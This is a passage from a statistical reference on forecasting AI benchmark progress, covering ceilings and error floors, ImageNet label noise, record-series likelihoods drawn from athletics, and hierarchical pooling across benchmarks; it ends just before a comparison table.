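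Suppose two logistic curves follow the same exponential at low scores, with growth rate r, but one has a ceiling of 80% and the other 100%. Near a score of 5% they differ by 0.06 points, while the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 0.7 points. When the lower curve reaches 40%, its midpoint, the gap is 4.4 points, and at 60% it is 10.6. Adjusting r in the fit can offset part of this gap, but only over a short stretch of the curve.

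The change at the midpoint follows from the growth equation. A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is r × (1 − A/K), so a plot of this rate against score is a straight line that falls from r to zero at the ceiling, K. Early scores all lie near the left end of the line and give a good estimate of r but a poor one of K, while the opposite is true of later scores, which lie near K. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found both effects in a model of population growth. Data from the early and middle periods gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, while data from the middle and late periods could not in practice determine the growth rate and starting size. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), a Bayesian study of tumour growth, uses a logistic curve fitted to exponential-phase data as its example of a model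 that the data cannot identify.

Data past the midpoint help estimate the ceiling only if the forecaster also trusts the assumed shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct an S-shaped curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Even infinitely many noise-free observations below the halfway point would not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. They also draw curves that agree up to the midpoint and then level off at different heights. A logistic fit gives a definite ceiling in all these cases because its formula makes the second half of the curve mirror the first.

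Sandberg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian test. They simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, took five noisy observations before its midpoint, and gave the ceiling a uniform prior between 0 and 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average posterior estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. The average was 1.04 when they fixed the growth rate at its true value. These averages are little evidence that the method is accurate, because the prior had a mean of 1, so a method that learned nothing from the data would also have averaged 1. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than in the average.

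They note that early fits are biased, tending to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the present. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly. The same caution applies to a midpoint that falls shortly before the forecast, as it did in the 2026 logistic fit to METR's time horizons.

### Three floors for the ImageNet contests

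The ImageNet contest series doesn't have the early-data problem in this form, because top-5 accuracy was already 72% in 2010. For a series like this the question is how far the error can fall, and the curve with a floor from the previous section suits it, with the floor c now unknown:

E(t) = c + a × e^(−rt)

Here a is how far the error is above the floor at the starting date. The floor has a noticeable effect on the trend only when the error is close to it. Subtracting a floor of 1% lowers the logarithm of the 2010 error by 0.04 and that of the 2017 error by 0.59, so the last few contests provide almost all the evidence about the floor.

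The following calculation is this reference's own. It compares floors of 0%, 1% and 2%, each with a prior probability of one third, on the eight contest results from 2010 to 2017. For each floor, log(E − c) follows a straight line in time with normal scatter, and the priors for log a, r and the logarithm of the scatter are flat. The floor of 0% gives the log-error line from the previous section. The posterior weight of a floor is proportional to its prior times its marginal likelihood, the probability of the results averaged over all values of the other parameters. In this model

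marginal likelihood ∝ SSR⁻³ × Πᵢ 1/(Eᵢ − c)

where SSR is again the sum of squared residuals. The exponent is half of six, the number of results minus the two line parameters. The product makes the three floors comparable by converting to the scale of the error, as in the earlier comparison of curves. It favours higher floors, because they predict that results will scatter less as the error approaches the floor. The SSR term here favours lower ones.

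| Floor c | Yearly shrinkage of the error above the floor | SSR | Relative marginal likelihood | Posterior weight | Curve falls below 1.5% | Median forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0.145 | 0.60 | 33% | 2017.8 | 0.62% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.217 | 1 | 54% | 2018.9 | 1.30% |
| 2% | 49% | 1.020 | 0.25 | 13% | never | 2.06% |

Based on these dates, the first contest with an error below 1.5% would have been in 2018 if there were no floor, and in 2019 if the floor were 1%. The posterior predictive probability of an error below 1.5% in 2020, averaged over the three floors, is about 83%. Most of the remaining 17% comes from the weight on the 2% floor.

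Eight results change the weights only a little. They favour the 1% floor over the 2% floor by a factor of four, and over no floor by a factor of 1.7. A forecaster who began with 80% on the 2% floor and 10% on each of the others would have ended with 55% on the 2% floor. The order of the two leading options also depends on how the model treats scatter. If the scatter applies to the logarithm of the whole error instead of the part above the floor, the curve with no floor fits slightly better than the one with a 1% floor.

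The later records are not strictly comparable with the contest results, but they rule out an error floor of 2%. A floor of 1% is still possible, since Florence's error of 0.98% is only ten images below it and the chance error is about 22 images. A more careful analysis would replace the three values with a continuous prior from zero to the current record, because the floor cannot be much higher than an error that a system has already achieved.

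### Outside evidence about ImageNet's floor

The obvious way to choose a prior for the error floor is to count the wrong labels, but estimates of their number vary widely. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, had people check them, and identified 2,916 errors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 6%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares earlier efforts to relabel the images and includes an estimate of about 20%.

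Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for ImageNet's validation set. They gathered suggestions from several image models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each suggested label was present. The resulting set, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they discarded the 3,163 images left without a label. The original labels score 90.02% against ReaL, while two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, score 90.55% and 90.54%.

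In the most thorough attempt, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, who drew boxes around the objects and could consult model suggestions. They judge about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. They also find that 33.3% of images have more than one valid label, against 11% to 22% in earlier studies. They attribute the difference to their original aim of labelling every object, which suggests that the share of images with several valid labels depends partly on how hard annotators look.

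Label errors are especially common among the images that models fail on. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that vision models often misclassify, have a wrong label. This figure relies partly on a single annotator, who accepted 29% of the wrong labels in a control test. Correcting for that raises it to 44%. The questions that models still get wrong are therefore a poor sample of the benchmark, and progress on them may slow well before the overall share of wrong labels would suggest.

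However, the share of wrong labels can be far higher than the floor on top-5 error. If 12% of labels are wrong, that is about 6,000 images, but Florence's error of 0.98% means it missed only 490. More than nine in ten of the wrong labels must therefore have been among its five guesses. This is plausible, because many wrong labels name a similar species or another object in the picture, which a model can include among five guesses. Top-1 error allows only one guess, so its floor should be higher. Ege Erdil, who modelled how ImageNet accuracy depends on computing power and better methods, put the lower bound on top-1 error at perhaps 1–2%, his estimate of the share of images with incorrect labels. He left out the larger group of ambiguous images because models do much better than chance on them and it is unclear where that improvement will end.

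Human error is an even less reliable guide. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators against GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner. The first had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% and the second 12.0%, and nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to consider the right category. The team estimated that an "optimistic" human would have an error rate of 2.4% on a set of 204 images. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) argued that ResNet's 3.6% was "probably hitting the limit", because annotators' preferences are hard to predict, but the 2016 contest winner had already reached 2.99%. The outside evidence available in 2017 pointed to a floor of 2% or more, and a forecaster who relied on it would have done worse than one who treated the three floors as equally likely.

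The relationship between error and training computation provides another kind of evidence. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of training computation, but that the largest models did not tend towards zero error. Its formula is E = a × C^(−b) + c, where C is computation, and it interprets c as support for a performance ceiling on ImageNet. This is useful evidence that an error floor exists for models of this kind trained in this way, but the size of the floor is harder to trust because, as in the contest series, only the few points nearest the floor determine it.

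A forecaster can also estimate the ceiling by combining existing models and measuring how much the combination improves on the best one. *How Classifiable Is It? (Part 1)*, by Downey and Slavitt, does this with the two or three best entries in data-science competitions. In a contest to tell honey bees from bumblebees, the combination still clearly beat the best single entry at the end, which suggested that scores would have improved with more time. In a contest to predict household poverty, the advantage disappeared after day 30, and scores hardly improved afterwards. The method gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so Downey and Slavitt used it to set the prior on the limit in their Bayesian model of record scores.

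Estimating the ceiling by combining models would have underestimated the room for improvement on ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues combined their three best models and got 89.03% on the original labels, against 88.38% for the best single model. The record has since reached 91.0%, which is 2.6 points above that single model and about four times the gain from combining. One reason may be that strong models share mistakes, which combining them cannot correct. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an analysis implying that the mistakes of better ImageNet models are typically a subset of those of weaker models. A small gain from combining models is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

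### Benchmarks with faulty questions

Some benchmarks have so many wrong answers in their key that the forecaster has to correct the scores before fitting anything. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is an example. Epoch AI reports that its first version had an error rate of 43% across the first three tiers of difficulty and 40% in the fourth. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an index, it rescales scores so that the best possible score becomes 1, and for multiple-choice tests it also sets the score from random guessing to 0. In a formula,

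adjusted score = (s − g) / (m − g)

where s is the raw score, g the score from guessing and m the best possible score. If g is zero and m is 57%, a raw score of 30% on the first three tiers becomes 53%. Where a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

Ignoring this correction distorts a logit trend, because the logit assumes a ceiling of 100%. The next table, also calculated for this reference, shows an invented system whose logit on the sound questions rises by the same amount every year. In the test it takes, 43% of the questions are faulty, and every answer to a faulty question is marked wrong.

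| Year | Share of sound questions solved | Raw score | Logit of share solved | Logit of raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11.4% | −1.39 | −2.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 28.5% | 0 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 80% | 45.6% | 1.39 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 53.6% | 2.77 | 0.15 |

The raw logits rise by 1.13, then 0.74, then 0.32, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. A straight line through the first three raw logits has a slope of 0.94 instead of 1.39, so it understates the rate of progress by a third. Extending the line gives a raw score of 70% for year 3, although the highest possible score is 57%.

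Assuming too low a ceiling causes the opposite problem. The corrected logit, log(A/(K − A)), grows without limit as the score A approaches the ceiling K and is undefined above it. For CoCa's top-1 accuracy of 91.0%, it is 2.31 with a ceiling of 100%, 2.50 with a ceiling of 98.5%, and 4.51 with a ceiling of 92%. An error floor of 1–2% therefore makes little difference at present scores. Erdil's model assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited computation and data. He likewise thought this acceptable for measuring past progress, but he did not trust the model for extrapolation, mainly because his dataset was small and not diverse enough.

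### Models that learn the labellers' habits

Rescaling for known errors assumes that no system ever matches a wrong answer in the key. This is nearly true for mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, but false for ImageNet. If no system could match the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues judge wrong, the highest possible top-1 accuracy would be about 88%, but the record is 91.0%. Either many of those labels were right, or the record holder predicted at least 1,500 of the wrong ones.

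Models can learn which of several correct labels ImageNet's labellers tended to choose, because the training and test labels came from the same process. Beyer and colleagues measured this effect by comparing models with a hypothetical "unbiased oracle" that sees every valid label for an image and picks one at random. They calculated its accuracy on 253 ambiguous categories, excluding finely divided animal categories, where human labels are unreliable. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. The Noisy Student model matched it 71.1% of the time. The best models also beat the oracle across the ambiguous categories as a whole, which means they had learned the labellers' preferences.

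The results of Volkov and colleagues allow an estimate of how often a model reproduces labels that are plainly wrong. EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, scores 91.33% on the original labels of the 48,114 images that show at least one valid category. It gets at most 42,570 right on the images where the old label agrees with the new ones, so it must have matched the old label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where the new annotation rejects that label. That is a third of them, and about as often as it gave a label that the new annotation accepts on those images. The old label may have been right in some of these cases, since the new annotators were not experts on species and were still checking their work.

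A benchmark's accuracy ceiling depends on how much of its label noise is random. Models can learn systematic noise, such as a preference for one of two synonyms, because it is predictable. They cannot match random noise, such as an annotator's slip, more often than chance allows. A count of wrong labels includes both kinds, so it overstates the error floor. To estimate the floor from that count, a forecaster also needs to know how much of the noise is predictable, and the only evidence on that is how well models have already done.

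The habits matter less for models that never trained on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, scores 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the new labels, while EVA-02 gains only 0.05 points. A record series that includes both kinds of model therefore mixes different effective ceilings.

Gains beyond the noise ceiling also represent less improvement than they seem to. Beyer and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Real mistakes remain, however. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that in an earlier study of the remaining errors, nearly half were valid alternative labels, while about 40% were mistakes that human reviewers could easily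 identify.

A forecast of the ImageNet score needs a different ceiling from a forecast of how well systems recognise objects. On the original labels, the floor on top-1 error could be anywhere from near zero to the current record of 9%, because models may keep gaining accuracy by learning more of the labellers' habits. On corrected labels, predictions that follow those habits count as errors. EVA-02 misclassifies about 4,150 of the 48,114 images under the new annotation, and the new annotators had rejected the old label on two-thirds of those.

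## Modelling the sequence of records

A record is the best of many attempts, and it can never get worse. The curves in the previous sections account for neither fact. They model each record as a point on a smooth trend with scatter on either side, which is how the power law could forecast a worse ImageNet error for 2018 than the 2017 winner had already achieved.

The alternative is to model each attempt at a benchmark as a random draw from a distribution of possible scores, with the record as the best draw so far. The forecaster estimates the distribution from the record series, then simulates further draws to see how far the record is likely to move. This method needs no trend curve, and the record still flattens because fewer draws beat it as it rises.

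### The likelihood of a record series

Suppose that attempts have scores X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, drawn independently from one distribution, and that higher scores are better. Let F(x) be the probability that an attempt scores x or less, and f(x) the probability density at x. The record after j attempts is Yⱼ, the highest of the first j scores.

The next record depends only on the current one and the new attempt:

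Yⱼ₊₁ = max(Yⱼ, Xⱼ₊₁)

The likelihood of the whole series is therefore a product with one factor per attempt. If the new attempt beats the record, its score is known exactly and it contributes the density f at that score. If it fails, the record stays at yⱼ. All that the series reveals about the attempt is that it scored no more than yⱼ, so it contributes the probability F(yⱼ). Multiplying the factors gives

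L = Π f(yᵢ) over attempts that set a record × Π F(yᵢ) over attempts that did not

The first attempt always counts as a record. For error rates or running times, where lower is better, a failed attempt contributes 1 − F instead of F. Statisticians call such an attempt censored, because they know only which side of a threshold it fell on.

Suppose the record after each of five attempts is 70%, 74%, 74%, 74% and 77%. The likelihood is f(70) × f(74) × F(74) × F(74) × f(77). The table compares two normal distributions that could have produced these scores.

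| Distribution of attempts | f(70) | f(74) | F(74)² | f(77) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 70, standard deviation 5 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.000086 |
| Mean 74, standard deviation 3 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.000147 |

The records favour the stronger distribution by a factor of 1.7, but leaving out the two failed attempts would raise the factor to 4.2. Failures are evidence that the typical attempt is weaker than the records suggest, and the record likelihood accounts for that evidence without requiring the scores of the failed attempts.

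### From athletics to Bayesian sampling

Sports statisticians developed this approach. In 1985 Peter Tryfos and Russell Blackmore treated athletic records as the outcome of a random process, as Science News' *Setting records randomly* recounts, and found systematic change rather than chance in 7 of 19 events. Smith (1988) allowed for systematic change by adding a trend to the likelihood for race times:

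L(β, θ) = Πₙ f(Zₙ − cₙ(β); θ)^δₙ × [1 − F(Zₙ − cₙ(β); θ)]^(1−δₙ)

Here Zₙ is the record in year n, and δₙ is 1 if someone broke the record that year and 0 otherwise. The trend cₙ(β) is the part of performance that improves over time, while f and F describe the random variation around it. Each year's best performance counts as one attempt. Smith chose the β and θ that maximise L, which is a maximum-likelihood fit rather than a Bayesian one. From the mile records of 1937 to 1985, he forecast the best time in each of the next 20 years, with 95% confidence bands. The record in any year is the lowest annual best time so far.

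Every ImageNet contest from 2010 to 2017 set a record, so in Smith's method δₙ is always 1 and the censored factor never appears. With a linear trend in log error and normal variation, the likelihood is therefore the same as that of the log-error line discussed in earlier sections, and the forecasts are just as overoptimistic. The record likelihood adds information only after a year without a record.

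Terpstra, in *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records*, instead models the probability that the record is broken, which can change over time, separately from the size of the improvement. This avoids any assumption about the attempts behind the records, but the forecaster has to extrapolate the probability of a new record directly.

The marathon provides a test of such forecasts. *When might we see a marathon world record*, published in Significance in 2014, applied Smith's model to the men's event, with a linear trend and a Gumbel distribution, which describes the extremes of large samples. It forecast that the year's best time would fall below two hours between 2030 and 2037, and that the record might do so a few years earlier. Downey (2013) extended a least-squares line through record speeds since 1970 and forecast a two-hour marathon in 2043. Downey (2023),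 *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, forecast 2036, plus or minus five years. Sebastian Sawe had run 1:59:30 in London by August 2026 (Mabe and Smith, 2026, *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*), earlier than all three forecasts.

The *Significance* forecast used only the best-fitting parameter values, so its band left out the uncertainty about them. A Bayesian version includes that uncertainty. Jaime Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom developed one in 2022 for records whose underlying attempts are unknown. They implemented it in the sampling library PyMC3, but had to write the record likelihood by hand because the library could not construct it.

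In their worked example, they drew 100 simulated attempts from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, kept only the running maximum, and tried to recover the two parameters. One fit used a normal prior for the mean, centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 3, and an exponential prior for the standard deviation, with a mean of 1. Another used uniform priors, from 0 to 20 for the mean and from 0.5 to 1.5 for the standard deviation. They chose these priors to lie near the true values, which a real forecaster could not do. They recommend simulating data from a prior to see whether it gives plausible records.

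To forecast, they draw a mean and a standard deviation from the posterior, simulate future attempts, and carry the record forward from its current value. Repeating this thousands of times gives the posterior predictive distribution. The probability that the record would pass 13 was about 17%, against 7% for a forecaster who knew the true parameters. (Their text says the forecast is 25 attempts ahead, but their code uses 50, and the 7% figure also corresponds to 50.) The probabilities differ because 100 values of a running maximum leave both the strength of a typical attempt and the variation between attempts quite uncertain.

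Sevilla and Lindbloom also forecast world records in athletics, assuming that performances follow a Gumbel distribution. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) later questioned that assumption in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, because the way improvements shrink in their own data suggests that the logarithms of the records, rather than the records themselves, follow a Gumbel distribution. They say the athletics results may need revising.

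### Record scores in ten competitions

DrivenData runs competitions in which data scientists submit predictions and see their scores on a leaderboard. Downey and Slavitt used the record likelihood to estimate how much further the scores in these competitions could improve. Their scores are penalties such as log loss, which punishes confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Each score has two parts:

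score = limit + error

The limit is the lowest penalty any model could achieve on the data, given that some of the outcome is due to chance. The error is the extra penalty from a model's shortcomings. Downey and Slavitt assume that the logarithm of the error has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, because the logarithms of the scores in a practice competition were roughly normal.

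With c for the limit, r for the current record, and φ and Φ for the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the two factors of the likelihood are:

submission that sets a record of s: φ((log(s − c) − μ)/σ) / (σ(s − c))

submission that fails: 1 − Φ((log(r − c) − μ)/σ)

Downey and Slavitt adapted this partial censoring from Sevilla and Lindbloom. They had the scores of submissions that failed to beat the record, but ignored the exact values because some are far worse than the record and give little information about the limit. The prior for the limit came from combining the best few models, as described in the previous section.

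Downey and Slavitt fitted the model to the first 28 days of ten competitions and compared the forecasts with the remaining days. In eight of the ten, the winning score fell inside the 90% posterior interval for the limit. In seven, the record stayed inside the 90% predictive interval. If the intervals were accurate and the competitions independent, eight or fewer successes would occur 26% of the time, and seven or fewer 7% of the time. Ten competitions are too few to tell a well-calibrated model from a somewhat overconfident one, and they call the results preliminary.

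The eight successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody observes the true limit and the winning score is only an upper bound on it. In the household poverty competition, the winning score was close to the median of the posterior for the limit, so about half of the posterior probability was on limits that competitors later beat. If the posterior were accurate, winning scores would tend to fall near the upper end of the interval or above it, since most competitions end with some room for improvement.

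After 28 days of the Hakuna Ma-data competition, the model estimated little room for improvement, but the scores quickly dropped below both the posterior and the predictive intervals. Downey and Slavitt point out that there were relatively few submissions in that time. A shortage of data should widen the intervals, but here it evidently did not widen them enough.

The paper suggests using the method on ImageNet but reports no fit to ImageNet data. The method would be harder to apply there than in a DrivenData competition, where the organisers log every submission, because published ImageNet results leave out most failed attempts.

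### How quickly records should dry up

If attempts come from one fixed distribution, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution's shape. Records soon become rare. The expected number of records reaches eight after about 1,700 attempts and nine after about 4,500.

Erdil and Sevilla prove the general result that the number of attempts needed for each new record grows by a factor of about e, or 2.7. If Nᵢ is the number of the attempt that sets the i-th record, then Nᵢ^(1/i) tends to e as i grows.

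1. Only the order of the scores matters, so each score can be replaced by its percentile. Every continuous distribution then becomes the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Given that attempt Nᵢ set a record, the record is still standing after k more attempts with probability Nᵢ/(Nᵢ + k).
3. The ratio Nᵢ₊₁/Nᵢ therefore exceeds x with a probability of about 1/x, and its logarithm exceeds y with a probability of about e^(−y). That is an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1.
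4. These logarithms are almost independent of one another, so log Nᵢ is a sum of i terms that average about 1. Dividing by i gives a number that tends to 1, and Nᵢ^(1/i) tends to e.

The factor of e is a geometric average. Step 3 shows that half of all records are broken before the number of attempts has doubled, while a few last so long that the arithmetic mean of the ratio is infinite. A single long wait is therefore weak evidence of anything. Over a long series, though, the waits should lengthen roughly exponentially if people make attempts at a constant rate.

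Erdil and Sevilla say that real records do not behave this way. In speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, and in machine learning benchmarks, they found that the gaps between records stayed constant or at most grew slowly and linearly. They consider this so obvious from the series that no statistical test is needed. Each of their 25 speedrunning categories had at least 50 records. With a fixed distribution, 50 records would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

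The benchmark series are much shorter, with at most 14 records, so the case against a constant rate depends on combining many series. The ImageNet contests are still clear evidence against it on their own. If every year had brought the same number of attempts from the same distribution, the chance of a new record in all eight years would have been 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/8, or 1 in 40,320.

### More attempts or better ones

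The obvious fix is to let the number of attempts grow. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest year sets a record equals that year's share of all attempts to date. The probability of a record in all eight contests would be 1.3% if attempts doubled every year and 48% if they grew tenfold every year.

The number of entries grew far more slowly than that. By the counts given earlier, the 2011 entries made up 30% of all entries to that date, and the 2017 entries at most about a third. Entries are a poor measure of attempts, because a team may try hundreds of designs before submitting one. Even so, attempts seem unlikely to have grown enough to be the whole explanation, and the distribution itself must have improved.

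The number of attempts can also grow through combining ideas. The economist Charles Jones models progress as a search over recipes, and Erdil and Sevilla describe how this avoids the problem. N recipes have 2^N subsets, each a possible attempt, so a steady supply of new recipes makes the number of possible attempts grow exponentially. The average time between records then settles to a constant. Downey similarly explains the steady rise in record running speeds by exponential growth in the number of potential runners, and expects the rise to continue for as long as that growth does.

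Erdil and Sevilla reject this repair. A forecaster who can choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records at all, so a good fit no longer supports the theory. The difficulty is easy to show on ImageNet, in another calculation made for this reference. Suppose no error is irreducible, and the chance that an attempt has an error below x is proportional to x^k when x is small. A large k means that very good attempts are rare. The best of N attempts then has an error of about

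E ∝ N^(−1/k)

If the total number of attempts N grows as e^(gt), the error shrinks as e^(−(g/k)t), which is a straight line in log error. If N grows in proportion to time, the error follows a power law in time. Two of the curves compared earlier therefore describe the same distribution of attempts and differ only in how the number of attempts grew over time.

The contest results give g/k as about 0.40 but don't determine g or k separately. If k = 1, the total number of attempts grew 1.5-fold a year, and if k = 5, it grew 7.4-fold. Both values of k fit the past results equally well. The next table shows the top-5 error each would give for 2020, starting from the 2017 record of 2.25%.

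| Attempts after 2017 | Error in 2020, k = 1 | Error in 2020, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total keeps growing at the old rate | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Yearly number stays at its 2017 level | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| No further attempts | 2.25% | 2.25% |

The actual record in 2020 was 1.2%, which would fit effort having levelled off. But a floor of 0.8% with no change in effort gives 1.16%, as shown in an earlier section. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the record series. If effort levelled off, a new burst of work would bring the error down quickly, whereas a floor would keep it from falling below 0.8%.

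Smith keeps one attempt a year and lets the distribution improve along a trend, so the estimated limit depends on the trend. Mabe and Smith used the ten fastest women's times from each Chicago marathon from 1998 to 2023 to calculate a posterior for the best possible time in 2024. With a linear trend, the probability that this limit was under 130 minutes was 3%. With a trend that could change slope in 2016, just before Nike introduced its Vaporfly shoes, it was 98%. When the change of slope was moved to 2010, it was 47%.

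Mabe and Smith report strong evidence that a trend with a change of slope fits better than a straight one, though the change need not be in 2016. Their method uses far more data than a record series, since it takes several finishing times from every race. Estimates of a benchmark's ceiling from a dozen records probably depend on the choice of trend at least as much as their results do.

### When people stop trying

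Effort can also fall when groups move from a popular benchmark to a harder one after a few years. The record stops rising, and a model that assumes a constant rate of attempts treats the months without a new record as a long run of failures. Each such month multiplies the likelihood by F(y), the probability that an attempt fails to beat the record y. The posterior shifts towards distributions in which the record is nearly unbeatable, so the estimated ceiling ends up just above the record.

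ImageNet shows how large this effect can be. In May 2022, CoCa set a top-1 record of 91.0% that had stood for 53 months by October 2026. Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the ceiling is close and each serious attempt has a 1% chance of beating the record, or there is plenty of room and the chance is 10%. If the forecaster assumes one serious attempt a month, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.90)⁵³, or 156, and the probability that the ceiling is close rises from 50% to 99.4%. If there were only five serious attempts in that time, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability is 62%.

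Nobody knows how many serious attempts on the record there were. A new backbone trained only on the benchmark's own images, for example, is not one. If the OmniVec results count, the record may have been broken during the quiet period.

Six-day footraces are a more extreme example. In the nineteenth century, they drew crowds of more than 10,000 people and offered prizes worth over a million of today's dollars, according to *Six-Day Footraces in the Post-Pedestrianism Era* (2019), but the sport was short-lived and later forgotten. A model that counted every year since then as a full attempt on the record would place the record close to the human limit. The paper estimates a 53% chance of a new men's record within a decade and a 21% chance of a new women's record.

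A forecaster can avoid the false ceiling by counting attempts instead of months, so that a week with no submissions adds no factors to the likelihood. DrivenData's competitions allow this, though the forecaster still has to assume how many submissions will come. Most benchmark histories don't, because groups seldom publish attempts that fall short. A forecaster who uses only published results leaves out failures and overrates the typical attempt, while one who assumes a failure in every month without a published result puts the ceiling too low.

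## Pooling many benchmarks in one model

A single benchmark rarely has enough records to support a curve with its own ceiling and speed. According to a count by Ott and colleagues (2022), reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), only 51% of 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision had results from three or more dates. Even popular tests have few records. Each of the five series that Krakauer fitted separately has only seven to ten.

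A hierarchical model fits all the benchmarks together. Each benchmark has its own parameters, but the model assumes that these parameters come from a shared distribution, which it also estimates. The estimates for a benchmark with a long history then depend mostly on its own data, while those for a benchmark with three records depend heavily on data from the others.

### Shrinkage with two benchmarks

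Suppose a forecaster wants to know how fast the logit of the score rises each year. Benchmark j has a true rate θⱼ, and a straight-line fit gives an estimate yⱼ with standard error sⱼ. The hierarchical model has two levels:

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, sⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average rate across benchmarks and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates around it. If μ and τ are known, the posterior mean for θⱼ is a weighted average of the benchmark's own estimate and the group average:

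posterior mean = wⱼ × yⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) × μ, where wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + sⱼ²)

The posterior standard deviation is sⱼ√wⱼ. Statisticians call the pull towards μ shrinkage.

In this invented example, μ is 0.5 a year and τ is 0.2. Benchmarks A and B both have an estimated rate of 0.9 and a current score of 50%, but A has three records and B has twelve.

| Benchmark | Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Pooled estimate | Score in 3 years, own estimate | Score in 3 years, pooled |
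|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 94% | 85% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 94% | 92% |

With only three records, A's fast start is more likely than B's to be luck, so the model moves A's estimate much further toward the group average. Shrinkage also depends on τ. A's pooled estimate would be 0.70 if τ were 0.4, and both benchmarks would get the group average of 0.5 if τ were zero.

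In practice the forecaster has to estimate μ and τ as well, and two benchmarks give almost no information about how much benchmarks differ, so the method needs dozens. It also assumes that the forecaster has no reason to expect faster progress on any particular benchmark than on the rest. If a benchmark is unusual in a known way, the group average will be misleading, and forecasters usually add that feature to the model as an explanatory variable.

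### A model of 254 benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla applied this idea to machine learning records. They collected results up to November 2021 from the website Papers with Code, keeping only measures that run from 0% to 100% and converting them to error rates. This gave them 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of fewer than four per benchmark and at most 13 on any one.

Their model predicts the size of the next improvement on the logit scale:

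log(logit Rₜ − logit Rₜ₊₁) = α + β × log t + ε

Rₜ is the t-th record error on a benchmark, α sets the size of the first improvement, the exponent β determines how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is normally distributed noise. Each benchmark can have its own α and β. Improvements shrink when β is negative and stay the same size when it is zero.

They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, holding back the last improvement on each as a test. The remaining 967 improvements gave a mean α of −1.545 and a mean β of −0.573 (95% confidence interval −0.686 to −0.460). The median first improvement is therefore 0.21 logits, which would reduce an error rate of 20% to 16.8%. The median tenth improvement is 0.057 logits, which would reduce the same error rate to 19.1%. Each time the number of records doubles, the median improvement shrinks by a third.

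They also tried exponential decay, in which β multiplies t instead of log t, so each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant proportion. The table compares how well the two models predicted the 254 held-back improvements. The L² measure squares the errors, so it gives large ones more weight than L¹ does.

| Forecast | Mean L² error | Mean L¹ error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |
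| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power law | 16.9% | 10.6% |

Both models clearly beat the forecast of no improvement, but that forecast is wrong every time because every test case is a record that somebody broke. Erdil and Sevilla did not report a harder comparison for machine learning, against a model that predicts the same typical improvement regardless of the number of earlier records. The power law and exponential decay performed almost equally well. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that benchmarks show diminishing returns but that their data cannot establish the form.

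A calculation made for this reference illustrates what pooling adds, using the ImageNet contests. Fitted to only the seven improvements from 2010 to 2017, the equation gives an exponent of +0.30, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 1.3, so these data are too few to show whether the improvements were growing or shrinking. The pooled model uses an exponent of −0.573 for every benchmark and adjusts only the level α. ImageNet's improvements were about 3.3 times as large as the group average implies, and shrinkage, with a weight of 55% on ImageNet's own data, reduces this factor to 1.9. The next table compares the median forecasts with the next four top-5 records, from June 2019 to November 2021.

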